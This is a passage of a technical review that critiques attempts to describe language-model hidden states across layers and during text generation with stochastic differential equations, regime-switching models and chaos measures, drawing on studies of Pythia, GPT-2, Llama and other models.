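The real cloud is U'S'V'ᵀ, so the two differ only in V. To compare their shapes, we can use their second moments, which are the averages of all products of two coordinates. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

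X̃X̃ᵀ = U'S'VᵀVS'U'ᵀ = U'S'²U'ᵀ = X'X'ᵀ.

The predicted cloud therefore has exactly the same second moments as the real one, whether or not the individual predictions are accurate. This is because the rule uses only U and S from each layer and does not use which state at the first layer became which state at the second.

Such a rule can fail badly. Suppose four texts have one-dimensional hidden states, which are −2, −1, 1 and 2 at the first layer and, in the same order, 2, −4, 4 and −2 at the second. The sum of squares rises from 10 to 40, so the rule doubles every value and predicts −4, −2, 2 and 4. These are the same four numbers as the real second-layer states, so no classifier could distinguish the two sets. Yet the individual predictions have a mean squared error of 20, while predicting zero for every text would give an error of 10.

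In general, the mean squared error along axis i is 2(1 − r_i) times the mean square of the real coordinates, where r_i is the correlation between the texts' coordinates on that axis at the two layers, computed without subtracting the means. The rule does better than predicting zero only when r_i is above one half. Ordinary least squares, which does use the pairing of states, has an error of 1 − r_i² times the same mean square, so it is never worse than the rule on the data used for the fit.

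A linear classifier is mainly sensitive to differences between the means of two clouds. The rule makes the means match closely but not exactly, because most of the average state lies along the first axis, which the rule carries over from one layer to the next. The method therefore almost guarantees accuracy near 50 percent. Accuracies of up to 61 percent show that the clouds still differ somewhat in their means or in features that second moments don't capture.

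The same problem affects the simulations. The drift alone gives the simulated cloud the right second moments at every layer, so adding independent noise must make it too wide. In the real data, adding the residuals to the predictions preserves the second moments because the two are not independent. If x̃ is the prediction and δ is the residual, x̃ and x̃ + δ have the same mean square along any axis, so the average of x̃δ must be minus half the average of δ². When the rule predicts a state far from the center, the real state tends to lie closer in. An SDE draws its noise independently of the state, so it can't reproduce this correction. The error is probably hard to see in plots of the four widest axes, where the real spread is large compared with the noise.

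### Noise that arrives all at once

The residual depends only on the end layer, which also conflicts with the SDE. A diffusion's noise variance starts at zero and grows as more layers pass. The residual is also zero at τ = 0, because the rotate-and-stretch rule returns the original state, but the fitted formula gives a variance of a exp(λt) there. The formula can therefore hold only from the first whole layer onwards, and the residual must jump from zero to nearly its full size within that layer.

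The derivation of the SDE drops this jump. It keeps the growth of the fitted variance with τ and omits the constant term a exp(λt). If we ignore any stretching of earlier kicks by the drift, the noise that the SDE produces between layers t and t + τ has a variance of

a exp(λ(t + τ)) − a exp(λt).

The SDE produces a fraction 1 − exp(−λτ) of the measured residual variance. For GPT-2, where λ = 0.18, this is only about 16 percent after one layer.

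Stretching can amplify the early noise, but it doesn't remove the discrepancy. If, for example, the drift stretches the noise in every direction so that its variance grows at the same rate λ as the measured residuals, the share becomes λτ.

| Layers ahead | Share of the measured variance, without stretching | Share with stretching at rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% |
| 4 | 51% | 72% |
| 10 | 83% | 180% |

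The SDE produces too little noise after one layer in both cases. With stretching, it also produces too much after ten layers. No choice of a can correct both errors, because multiplying the noise by a constant changes all the shares by the same factor.

The error along each axis is 2(1 − r_i) times the mean square of the real coordinates. That mean square depends only on the end layer, so the starting layer affects the error only through the correlation r_i. If the residual variance is about the same for one layer ahead as for ten, the correlations must, on average, hardly fall with distance.

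One possible reason is that the singular value decomposition fails to match the right axes. When a cloud has nearly the same width in several directions, its axes in those directions are almost arbitrary, just as a circle has no longest diameter. A small change between layers can then rotate the axes a lot or change their order. The correlations r_i would drop close to zero after one layer and stay there. Sarfati and colleagues show slow rotation only for the first four of the 1,024 axes.

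If most of the other axes are mismatched in this way, the error along each of them is about twice the mean square of the real coordinates, whatever the starting layer. The residuals would also look normally distributed in the original coordinates, because each is a sum of contributions from hundreds of axes. The noise term would then mostly reflect the choice of axes rather than how unpredictable the network's steps are. Comparing the residual variance with the variance of the real cloud along each axis would test this.

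### Equal variances and equal directions

Sarfati and colleagues describe the noise as isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Their evidence is that the residuals have nearly the same distribution in almost all of the 1,024 original coordinates, and that a sample of coordinates shows no visible correlations. The correlations matter because coordinates can have equal variances even when the noise is not isotropic. For example, if noise in a plane always moves a point along the diagonal, both coordinates have the same variance, but there is no noise in the perpendicular direction.

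The correlation between coordinates would make this obvious in two dimensions, but it can be too small to notice in 1,024. Suppose the noise has variance 51 along one direction and 1 along every perpendicular direction, and that the first direction has components of equal size in all the coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of about 1.05, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.05 or −0.05. The published plot shows correlations among 32 coordinates on a colour scale from −1 to 1, where values this small are nearly invisible.

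The singular values make isotropic noise unlikely. Along axis i, the mean squared residual can be at most four times the mean square of the real coordinates, since r_i is never below −1, so the residuals must be very small where the cloud is very narrow. In GPT-2 the singular values fall by several orders of magnitude from the widest axis to the narrowest. The residuals could therefore be equally large along all axes only if the rule predicted the wide directions almost perfectly.

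Isotropic noise also fits poorly with the finding that the paths stay near a surface of about 256 dimensions. Three quarters of the noise variance lies in the other 768 dimensions, so the noise keeps pushing a simulated path away from the surface. A noise term with a full covariance matrix would avoid this by allowing the noise strength to differ by direction. Quemy fitted such a term to averaged paths in Pythia and found that the noise is correlated between directions and changes with the state.

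## Does the fitted equation survive held-out tests?

A fitted equation can match the clouds without moving individual states correctly, so it also has to predict the steps of states left out of the fit. Quemy ran this test on Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and repeated much of it on Pythia-410M, which has 24. Sarfati and colleagues had assumed a linear drift and equally strong noise in every direction. Quemy allowed a nonlinear drift and noise that varied with direction and position, then checked whether the predictions improved.

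### One average path for each vocabulary entry

In Quemy's data, the path of "dog" is the average hidden state at each layer over all positions where "dog" comes next. The path of a single token depends on its context and is probably unique, so it is hard to study statistically. Averaging makes the statistics possible by giving one path per vocabulary entry. The fitted equation therefore describes how the average hidden state preceding a word changes across layers, and a particular occurrence of the word may not follow it.

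Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to at most 128 tokens, through Pythia-160M and averaged each token's activations over its occurrences. After he dropped tokens with fewer than five occurrences, 25,268 average paths remained. Each path has one point for the embedding and one for each of the 12 layers, all in 768 dimensions. He fitted the equation to 80 percent of the tokens and tested it on the other 20 percent. Because he split the vocabulary rather than the articles, "cat" may be in the training set and "cats" in the test set, with both averages drawn from the same articles. A good score therefore mainly shows that the equation can interpolate between words.

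The averages for rare tokens are noisy. To measure the noise, Quemy split each token's occurrences into two random halves and compared the two averages at the final layer. For tokens with five occurrences, the noise was 40 percent of the typical distance between different tokens. It was 21 percent for tokens with ten to a hundred occurrences and 2 percent for those with more than a thousand.

For most tests, he also reduced the 768 coordinates to 16 principal components, using the same axes at every layer. Hidden states grow with depth, so he first scaled each layer's cloud of states to the same size to keep the late layers from determining the axes. The 16 components hold 83 percent of the variance of all the rescaled clouds combined, but the share within a single layer is 12 percent before the first layer, 79 percent in the middle of the network and 52 percent at the output.

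### Three ways to predict a step

Each transition between layers has its own drift a and noise covariance D. If z is the reduced state, the law is

z(l+1) = z(l) + a_l(z(l)) + √D_l(z(l)) ξ,

where ξ is a fresh normal draw for every token and transition. Quemy estimated the drift in three ways. The affine estimate is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The quadratic estimate adds the products of all pairs of coordinates, which gives 153 coefficients for each predicted coordinate at a width of 16.

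The Kramers–Moyal estimate assumes no formula for the drift. To predict the step at a point x, it finds the 64 nearest training states and uses their average step as the drift. The covariance of those 64 steps around their average gives the noise. In theory, the drift is the limit

a(x) = lim (1/τ) E[x(t+τ) − x(t) | x(t) = x]

as the sampling interval τ goes to zero, where E[… | x(t) = x] is the average over paths that pass through x at time t. The diffusion comes from the corresponding average of squared changes.

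A network has no states between layers, so the sampling interval τ can't be shorter than one layer. *Finite sampling interval effects in Kramers-Moyal analysis* (Lade, 2009) describes how long intervals distort the estimated coefficients. The earlier one-dimensional example had the same problem. Quemy's coefficients therefore describe changes over whole layers, and he cautions that the noise is whatever the drift fails to explain and that he hasn't established that it is a diffusion.

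A second difficulty is sparse data. *kramersmoyal* (2019), which presents software for computing these coefficients, notes that estimates tend to be inaccurate where there are few data points. Adding coordinates makes this worse because neighbours move farther away. When Quemy went from 8 to 64 components, the neighbourhood grew from 11 to 28 percent of the cloud's radius. The local estimate predicted held-out steps better than the affine map at all 12 transitions with 8 components, at 11 with 16, at 5 with 32 and at 1 with 64. A similar weakness may explain why Kayal and Dashti's kernel method did poorly, since it also relies on distances between states, in 2,048 dimensions.

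The quadratic map doesn't need close neighbours, and it did better than the affine map at nearly every width:

| Model | Components | Median R², quadratic | Median R², affine | Transitions where quadratic is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 16 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 12 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 12 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 12 of 12 |
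| Pythia-410M | 8 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 24 of 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 16 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 24 of 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 24 of 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 64 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 9 of 24 |

A shortage of data probably explains the exception in the last row. With 64 components, the quadratic map needs 2,145 coefficients per predicted coordinate, and Quemy had only 9,549 training paths for Pythia-410M. When he cut the Pythia-160M data to the same number of paths, the quadratic map won only 4 times at this width, down from 12. Its margin was largest at the last transition, where the recorded step includes the model's final normalization, a nonlinear operation. Without that normalization, the quadratic map still won all the transitions he compared in both models.

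The form of the noise matters about as much as the form of the drift. Quemy scored each law by the log-likelihood of the real step, in nats. Each extra nat means the law gave the real step about 2.7 times the probability density. When both laws had noise correlated between directions, the local estimate beat the affine map at all 12 transitions, by 1.1 to 7.6 nats. But an affine map with correlated noise beat a local estimate with uncorrelated noise at 8 of the 12. Even a law with correlated noise that predicts the same average step for every token beat that local estimate at four transitions in Quemy's table, though he counts three in the text. For these averaged paths, assuming equal and independent noise in every direction loses a lot of accuracy.

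### Curved steps or a curved cloud?

A quadratic rule can predict held-out steps better than a linear one even if the layers act linearly. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, x and y, and a layer acts linearly by adding 0.5y to x and leaving y unchanged. If all the states lie on the parabola y = x² and only x is recorded, the step in x is 0.5x², which is quadratic. If the states instead follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the best guess of y from x is a linear function, so the average step is also linear in x.

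Quemy tested for this effect with an artificial flow. At each transition he fitted an affine map to all 768 coordinates, applied it to the real states and added the leftover error from another token chosen at random, so the flow has no nonlinear drift at full width. After he reduced it to 16 components, the quadratic map still fit better than the affine one at all 12 transitions, with a margin 88 percent as large as in the real data. When he repeated the construction with states drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the real mean and covariance, the quadratic map did not fit better at any transition. Most of the curvature at 16 components therefore comes from the shape of the distribution of states.

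*Geometric and projection effects in Kramers-Moyal analysis* (2009) describes a similar problem in physics. A particle diffuses freely on a sphere while an observer records only its height. No force acts on the particle, but its height drifts toward the equator because near a pole every direction leads away from the pole. The paper also notes that a projected motion is generally not memoryless, since the hidden coordinates affect what happens next, although the estimated coefficients can still be informative. Quemy's reduced states leave out 752 coordinates, so they may not be memoryless either.

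The averaged steps are much less nonlinear at full width. An affine map explained between 58 and 91 percent of their variance, and a neural network that could learn nonlinear corrections added only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points. To check how much nonlinearity the network might miss, Quemy added a known nonlinear term worth 10 percent, and the network recovered about 55 percent of it. After correcting for this, he estimates that 3.4 percent of the averaged step is non-affine.

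The same procedure on 64,000 individual hidden states gave a non-affine share of 2 to 25 percent, with a median of 17 percent. The uncorrected median gain was about half as large, so the 17 percent figure depends on the assumption that real nonlinearity is as hard to detect as planted nonlinearity. With or without the correction, the individual states are clearly less affine than the averages. Averaging cancels much of the context-specific variation, and it probably also confines the data to a smaller region, where a curve is closer to a straight line. For example, if individual states range from −1 to 1, their squares vary by 1, but if the averages range only from −0.1 to 0.1, their squares vary by 0.01.

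Nonlinearity accounts for only part of the variance that the affine map leaves unexplained. At the least predictable transition, the map leaves 55 percent of the variance of individual steps unexplained, while the largest non-affine share at any transition is 25 percent. Much of the rest probably depends on the other tokens in the text.

### Do layers push states toward denser regions?

A drift can be nonlinear and still follow a simple principle. Quemy tested whether it points toward regions where the hidden states of the whole vocabulary are crowded together:

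a(x) = D(x)∇log p(x).

Here p is the density of the cloud at a given layer, and ∇log p points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. (D absorbs the factor of ½ from the earlier formula.) In the rule x' = 0.5x + 0.3ξ, for example, the particles eventually form a bell curve around zero, and the drift pulls each one toward the dense centre. If language models worked this way, knowing where hidden states lie would be enough to predict which way each one moves next.

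Quemy estimated the direction of rising density at each token from its 48 nearest neighbours and computed the cosine between that direction and the token's actual step. As a baseline, he paired each step with the density direction of another token. The average cosine differed from the baseline by −0.008, and the difference at individual transitions ranged from −0.116 to +0.053. The tokens did not move consistently toward or away from denser regions.

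An average near zero could also mean that the method can't detect such movement, so Quemy tested it on an artificial process with the same number of points, in which the drift follows the log-density exactly. The alignment in this process was about 0.90 with 16 components and 0.79 with 128, while the alignment for Pythia-160M stayed near zero at every width. It was also near zero for Pythia-410M, for a second text collection, the Pile, and for unaveraged hidden states.

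A noise matrix D that varies by direction can turn the drift away from ∇log p, which might hide a real relationship. But if D is positive definite, meaning that there is some noise in every direction, the angle between D∇log p and ∇log p is always less than 90 degrees. The hypothesis therefore requires the inner product of the drift and the density gradient to be positive for every token. In six artificial processes with different kinds of D, it was always positive. In the real data, it was positive for 48 percent of tokens, compared with 49 percent after mispairing, so no positive definite D can make the hypothesis fit the data.

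Movement common to all tokens could also confound the test. It makes up about 76 percent of the squared length of a typical step, and adding a shared shift of that size to the artificial process lowered its alignment from 0.90 to 0.42. Subtracting the average step at each transition restored that alignment to 0.90 but left the alignment in the real data at −0.02.

This is good evidence that the drift doesn't follow the log-density, at least in small Pythia models, but it doesn't rule out every kind of downhill motion. Downhill drift follows the log-density when a cloud of particles has settled into a balance between drift and noise, and a 12-layer network may never reach that balance. Before then, particles can roll downhill and still move away from the densest part of their cloud, as they do when they start in a bell curve on top of a hill.

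### Another landscape, with some rotation

Quemy next looked for any potential that could produce the drift. A potential is a function V that assigns a height to every point, and the drift it produces is −∇V, the direction of steepest descent. He fitted V as a cubic polynomial, so its gradient is quadratic, like the unrestricted drift. After he removed the average step, the best potential explained between 55 and 96 percent of what the unrestricted drift explained on held-out tokens, depending on the layer. He hasn't identified what the potential represents.

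The remaining 4 to 45 percent is rotation, which no potential can produce. For example, the drift (−y, x) carries a point around a circle, and a point can't go downhill all the way around and return to its starting height. A linear drift Ax is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(A + Aᵀ)x, which comes from a potential, and an antisymmetric part, ½(A − Aᵀ)x, which is the rotation.

A drift can have a rotational part in this sense even if no state moves in a circle. Suppose a layer reads the first coordinate of a state and adds it to the second, so that the drift is (0, x). Every state moves straight up or down, but the drift is the sum of a potential part, ½(y, x), and a rotational part of equal size, ½(−y, x). Transformer blocks often read from one direction and write to another, so a rotational share of this size is not surprising.

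Some of the measured rotation is also an artefact of reducing the activations to 16 components. Quemy made an artificial flow whose linear map was symmetric, and so had no rotation at full width, but it still showed a rotational share of 1 to 23 percent after the reduction. A flow with the real linear map and no nonlinearity showed 3 to 42 percent, nearly the same range as the real data, so the rotation comes mainly from the linear part of the layers. The shares depend on how strongly the fit penalizes large coefficients. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger raised the share at the last transition from 4 to 19 percent but didn't change the ranking of the transitions.

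For larger models, the best evidence comes from exact Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a layer changes small differences between states. Fernando and Guitchounts (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2026) computed them at full width for 1,000 Wikipedia samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one.

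A layer's Jacobian includes the identity matrix, which carries the old state forward and is symmetric. The late layers of Llama look symmetric, as if they followed a potential, because their additions change small differences less, so the identity makes up more of the Jacobian. Quemy also found the most symmetric map at the last transition. But the drift concerns only what the layer adds. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

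Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians are complex, which indicates rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. That percentage alone is weak evidence of learned structure, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers has on average only about 51 real eigenvalues, which leaves about 99 percent complex.

### Why simulated tokens end up too close together

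Quemy simulated each held-out token by starting at its real state before the first layer and applying the fitted law 12 times, with a fresh random draw at each step. The simulated tokens were too close together. Their spread was 0.53 times the real spread in the middle of the network, 0.87 times just before the last transition, and about 0.25 times after it.

Repeated averaging over neighbours probably didn't shrink the cloud here, although it could do so on its own. The same procedure doubled the spread of an artificial process whose spread should have stayed constant, and chaining the fitted linear maps gave 1.7 times the real spread.

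The independent draws are a more likely cause. In the earlier "bank" example, 12 independent pushes of size 1 gave a typical displacement of about 3.5, while 12 pushes in the same direction gave 12. If the direction persists only partially, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two pushes, the variance is 12 + 132 × 0.2 = 38.4, and the typical displacement rises to about 6.2.

Quemy tested the explanation by replacing the independent draws for each simulated token with the whole sequence of residuals, or prediction errors, from one real token. The drift and the size of the noise at each layer stayed the same. Across the first 11 transitions, the simulated spread was then 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times with independent draws. At the last transition it was still too small, at 0.47 times the real spread.

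He concludes that the fitted noise combines lasting features of each token with step-to-step randomness. From the first state to the last, tokens largely keep their rank in how closely they align with the cloud's average direction, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Their ranks by local density are at least as stable. These results also support his conclusion, but only indirectly, because the residual connection carries old states forward and would preserve some of the ranking even if the steps were independent. The ranking by vector length was less consistent, with a correlation between the first and last states of −0.17 in Pythia-160M and +0.47 in Pythia-410M.

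The rollout result is strong evidence that a token's residuals are related across layers, which conflicts with an SDE's assumption that noise is memoryless. It doesn't establish that the part that persists across layers is the token's identity, because a real residual sequence preserves every relationship between layers, including temporary ones. The coordinates outside the 16 components could also push a token in the same direction for several layers.

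Sampling error is another possible explanation. If a word occurs five times, its average at every layer comes from the same five contexts, so any peculiarity of those contexts will also persist along the path. Repeating the rollouts with only tokens that occur more than a thousand times would help separate this effect from a real property of the word. Repeating them at a larger width would help separate out the effect of the missing coordinates.

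Changes that a fitted equation treats as noise can also affect the model's output. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) predicted each token's next state with a map fitted to similar states, replaced the real state with the prediction and ran the remaining layers. Larger prediction errors tended to produce larger changes in the output. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2.

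A correlation of this kind is partly expected, since a large random disturbance would usually change the output more than a small one. Yoo's comparison of linear maps with small neural networks is more informative. The networks had a slightly larger average error, 0.43 of the state's length against 0.41, but changed the output only about half as much. The size of a fitted law's error therefore doesn't determine how much it changes the output, and a good R² doesn't guarantee that the language model would still make the same predictions.

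### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have repeated Quemy's tests outside the Pythia family. The closest work on larger and newer models, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), tracks two summary numbers for each document instead of its hidden states. The study ran 96 long documents through eight trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite families. The first number, measured at each layer, is how far a document's average state is from that of the other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. The second is the effective number of directions in which those tokens vary.

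If x is the pair of logarithms of these numbers and v is its change from one layer to the next, their equation is

v(l+1) = αv(l) + F(x(l)) + η(l).

F is the average push at a given position, η is the noise, and α measures how much of the previous step carries over into the next. α was 0.29 in 156 networks with random weights and −0.001 (with an uncertainty of about 0.03) in the trained models. The push in the trained models slowly drew documents toward a common region, with differences between paths shrinking by about 1.1 percent per layer, or roughly 28 percent over 30 layers.

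An α of zero can be consistent with the persistent noise in Quemy's rollouts, because the two fits concern different things. A summary of thousands of tokens can lose the features that distinguish one token from another. α can also be zero because two effects cancel. Lasting pushes make successive steps similar, while brief fluctuations around a steady path make them point in opposite directions, because a state that is too high at one layer raises the step into that layer and lowers the step out of it.

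In a typical part of the fitted region, the drift in this equation is also about half the standard deviation of the noise, whereas Quemy's drift explains most of the variance of the steps. This may be partly because Song and colleagues use one equation for all layers and all eight models, so any difference between layers at the same position counts as noise. Their results kept the same signs when they left out any one architecture, but they didn't test how well the equation predicts the steps of new documents or whether it can generate whole paths.

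*Latent Flow Transformer* (2025) trains a flow to replace some of the layers of Pythia-410M. It reports a limited initial loss of performance, with significant recovery after further training. A learned law of motion can therefore replace some layers of a small language model when it is trained to reproduce their output. Quemy's law, by contrast, was a regression on average steps, and he says it doesn't yet work as a substitute for the layers.

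## Does the description fit generated text better than it fits depth?

Across layers, an SDE has to describe at most about a hundred steps, each with its own weights, on a path that contains no real randomness. An SDE looks better suited to generation, where each new token is a step. The model uses the same weights for every token, so a single rule of motion applies throughout. A long answer has thousands of steps, enough to study whether the path settles down or keeps returning to the same region. When the model samples its tokens, the path is also random.

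The state is harder to define, though. Farid describes generation as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state, but the state in this chain is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier value. Most studies instead follow a single vector, usually the final-layer hidden state of the newest token. That vector determines the probabilities of the next token but not the next vector, because attention also draws on all the earlier tokens. For example, two texts can have nearly the same vector after a full stop, because a new paragraph is likely next in both, and then continue on different subjects. An equation for the vector alone treats that difference as noise, just as it treats omitted context across layers.

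The distribution of sampling noise also fits an SDE poorly. Given the text so far, the only random event is the choice of the next token, and each choice leads to exactly one next vector. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70 percent and "Lyon" 30 percent, the next vector is at one of two points. A bell curve with the same mean and variance puts much of its probability between them. The distribution may become smoother over a whole sentence, as many such choices combine.

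### Four regimes between sentences

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh therefore treated each sentence as a step. They recorded the final-layer hidden state after each sentence as eight models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 2 70B, answered standard tests of arithmetic, reading and common sense. This gave about 9,800 paths with 40,000 steps in total, or only about four steps per path. To make the fit manageable, they kept 40 principal components, which account for about half the variance.

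A single linear rule for the next state reached an R² of 0.51. Its errors formed several clusters instead of one bell curve, and statistical criteria that penalize extra clusters favoured four. Carson and Reisizadeh then fitted a switching linear model, in which the path is always in one of four hidden regimes:

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_Z Vᵀh(t) + b_Z) + ε_Z.

Here h(t) is the hidden state after sentence t, and the columns of V are the 40 directions. Each regime Z has its own matrix M_Z, constant push b_Z and normally distributed noise ε_Z. A table gives the probability of moving from each regime to every other between sentences.

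Suppose the state is a single number, which regime A halves and regime B increases by 1. From a state of 2, A leads to 1 and B to 3. If A has an 80 percent probability given the earlier states, the model predicts a next state of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

The switching model reached an R² of 0.68 on paths left out of the fit. Carson and Reisizadeh report that simulated paths reproduce the step lengths, the correlations over time and the share of time in each regime. They interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, or getting stuck in a failing loop, but they don't compare the regimes with labelled text, so these names are conjectures.

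### Other ways to get clusters

Before fitting, Carson and Reisizadeh removed every step of length 10 or less in normalized units because they considered such steps mostly jitter. They don't report how many they removed. A filter like this can create clusters by itself. If one-dimensional steps follow a bell curve around zero and we delete the middle, two humps remain. In 40 dimensions, the deletion can leave a hole in the cloud of steps, and several bell curves placed around the hole fit better than one. Repeating the analysis with a lower threshold, or none, would show whether the four regimes depend on the filter.

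The clusters could also reflect which model wrote the text. Part of the evidence for regimes is that a histogram of error lengths has several peaks. In 40 dimensions, a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate nearly always has a length between about 5 and 8. If a second model's errors are twice as large, their lengths lie between about 10 and 15. Pooling the two models' errors gives two peaks, even if neither model changes regime.

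A table of regimes by model would test this, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't explain how it maps the models' hidden states into a common space. Hidden states have 2,048 coordinates in Gemma 2B and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B, and individual coordinates don't correspond even between models of the same width.

The position of a sentence in the answer is a third possible cause. Paths have about four steps, so roughly a quarter of the steps lead to the last sentence. After that sentence, the model uses the final-layer state to predict the end of the text instead of the start of another sentence. These states could form a cluster whatever reasoning came before them.

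Some of the results come from fits to a single model. A switching model fitted to Llama 2 70B on arithmetic problems reached an R² of 0.73 on the same model and task and 0.65 on questions that need several steps of reasoning, so a high score doesn't require pooling. The same fit reached only 0.48 on Mistral 7B's arithmetic and 0.28 on Phi-3 Medium's answers to questions about everyday physics. Because the rule differs this much between models, model identity is a more serious concern for the pooled clusters. The paper gives no single-regime scores for these fits, so we can't tell from them whether switching helped.

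A separate experiment on misinformation does allow that comparison. It used about 3,000 paths of roughly 50 sentences each from Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B. In some paths, the experimenters inserted misleading prompts at set steps to persuade the language model of a false claim. A three-regime model reached an R² of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, against 0.35 and 0.33 for a single linear rule. (The paper's text gives about 0.45 for the linear rule, which doesn't match its table.) Pooling can't explain this gain, because each language model has its own score. But a model with regimes can accommodate the changes caused by the inserted prompts, while a single linear rule can't. The result therefore doesn't establish that a language model switches between phases of reasoning without such prompts.

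### What the rise in R² measures

The increase from 0.51 to 0.68 reflects two changes, because the switching model adds regimes and also works in 40 dimensions, which the single rule apparently does not. When Carson and Reisizadeh removed parts of the model one at a time, a single rule in 40 dimensions scored 0.58 and the full model scored 0.74. By that comparison, regimes add about 0.16 to the score. Carson and Reisizadeh don't explain why the full model scores 0.74 in this test and 0.68 elsewhere.

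The baseline R² of 0.51 for steps may mean very little, because we would expect almost the same value if each sentence had no relation to the one before. Suppose successive states are independent points around a common centre. The step is the new state minus the old one, and each state contributes half of the step's variance. A linear rule given the old state can predict that state's contribution exactly, so it explains half of the variance.

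Carson and Reisizadeh say their scores measure how well the next state is predicted, not the step. If so, independent states would give a score of zero, but pooling data from different models can inflate it. Suppose one model's states vary around +3 and another's around −3, each with a variance of 1 and no relation between sentences. The correlation between successive states in the pooled data is then 0.9. A linear rule has an R² of 0.81, even though the current state helps predict the next only by indicating which model produced it.

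The test of the switching model may also have a leak. Predicting the next state requires the probability of each regime, which a fair test may estimate only from states up to the present. The main text defines the probability that way, but the calculation method it names and the formula in the appendix use the entire path, including the state to be predicted. The effect can be large. If each step is +1 or −1 by a coin toss, plus an error of standard deviation 0.1, past states can't predict the step at all, but inferring the regime from the step itself would still give an R² of 0.99.

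These scores can't show that an SDE fits generation better than depth. Quemy's quadratic rule reached a median R² of 0.83 across the layers of Pythia-160M, but that score is for averaged paths in 16 components. A fairer comparison would use the same model, individual tokens and the same baselines for both depth and generation, and nobody appears to have made one.

### When two nearly identical runs separate

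Chaos is one possible reason why a fitted rule might not predict the path well. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially on average while the paths stay within a bounded region. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 reasoning model. They always chose the most probable token, so generation involved no sampling noise. They added a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings and compared the new run with others that had started almost identically.

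In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then one run produced a different token, and the hidden states separated quickly. The distance did not grow smoothly, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that they can't obtain a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, the rate of exponential growth.

Choosing the top token can produce this pattern without chaos. If two tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.99, raising the lower one by 0.02 reverses the choice, and the two runs then continue from different texts. Rounding to whole numbers similarly turns the small difference between 0.499 and 0.501 into a difference of 1, without any exponential growth.

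Varying the size of the initial disturbance could distinguish the two explanations. If the hidden difference grows exponentially at a rate λ per token, halving the disturbance delays the first different token by a fixed (ln 2)/λ tokens. If the difference doesn't grow and the runs separate at the first near-tie, halving the disturbance makes near-ties that can separate them about half as common and roughly doubles the wait. The paper doesn't report this comparison. Its disturbances are also close to the rounding error of the 16-bit arithmetic, so they can't be made much smaller.

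An experiment with restricted attention gives some evidence against self-sustaining growth. Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The runs diverged almost at once with a very short window and after a delay with a long one. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the altered prompt moved out of range while the two texts were still identical. By then the disturbance had already affected the hidden states of later tokens. In a chaotic system those small differences should have kept growing, unless rounding had erased them. The experiment does support the paper's claim that attention carries the disturbance forward.

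Recurrence plots are also used to argue for chaos. They mark every pair of times at which the hidden state is nearly the same, and a diagonal line appears when one stretch of the path closely follows an earlier one. Jaca and colleagues think the many short diagonals in the last layer resemble those of chaotic systems. Repeated wording would also produce such lines. When Farid measured GPT-2 over ten prompts, the median share of marked points on diagonals was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.3, where the text tended to repeat itself. It fell to 0.32 at 0.9, where the text was coherent, and to 0.17 at 1.6, where it was not. Always choosing the most likely token encourages repetition, so the plots should be compared with plots that exclude repeated phrases.

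The most useful result for fitting an equation is that distances between single hidden states were noisy and matched differences in meaning poorly. Averages over 16-token windows gave clearer curves. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the system's state is spread over the whole context, and they compare generation to systems whose motion depends on a stretch of their past. A memoryless equation for the newest vector leaves out most of that state, even if the equation has a few regimes.

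### Is a false answer an attractor?

An attractor is a state or set of states to which nearby paths return after a small disturbance. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that false answers behave this way in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar sampled 20 completions at a temperature of 0.7 for each of 61 prompts designed to provoke errors, and classified each completion as correct or false by searching for certain words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, after "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw", the right answer, and sometimes "Yangon".

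The two kinds of run start from the same hidden state, and in 23 of 25 prompts their predictions differed clearly right after the first generated token. Akarlar calls this an early commitment. But once one text contains "Naypyidaw" and the other "Yangon", the model has different inputs, so we would expect its predictions to differ with or without an attractor.

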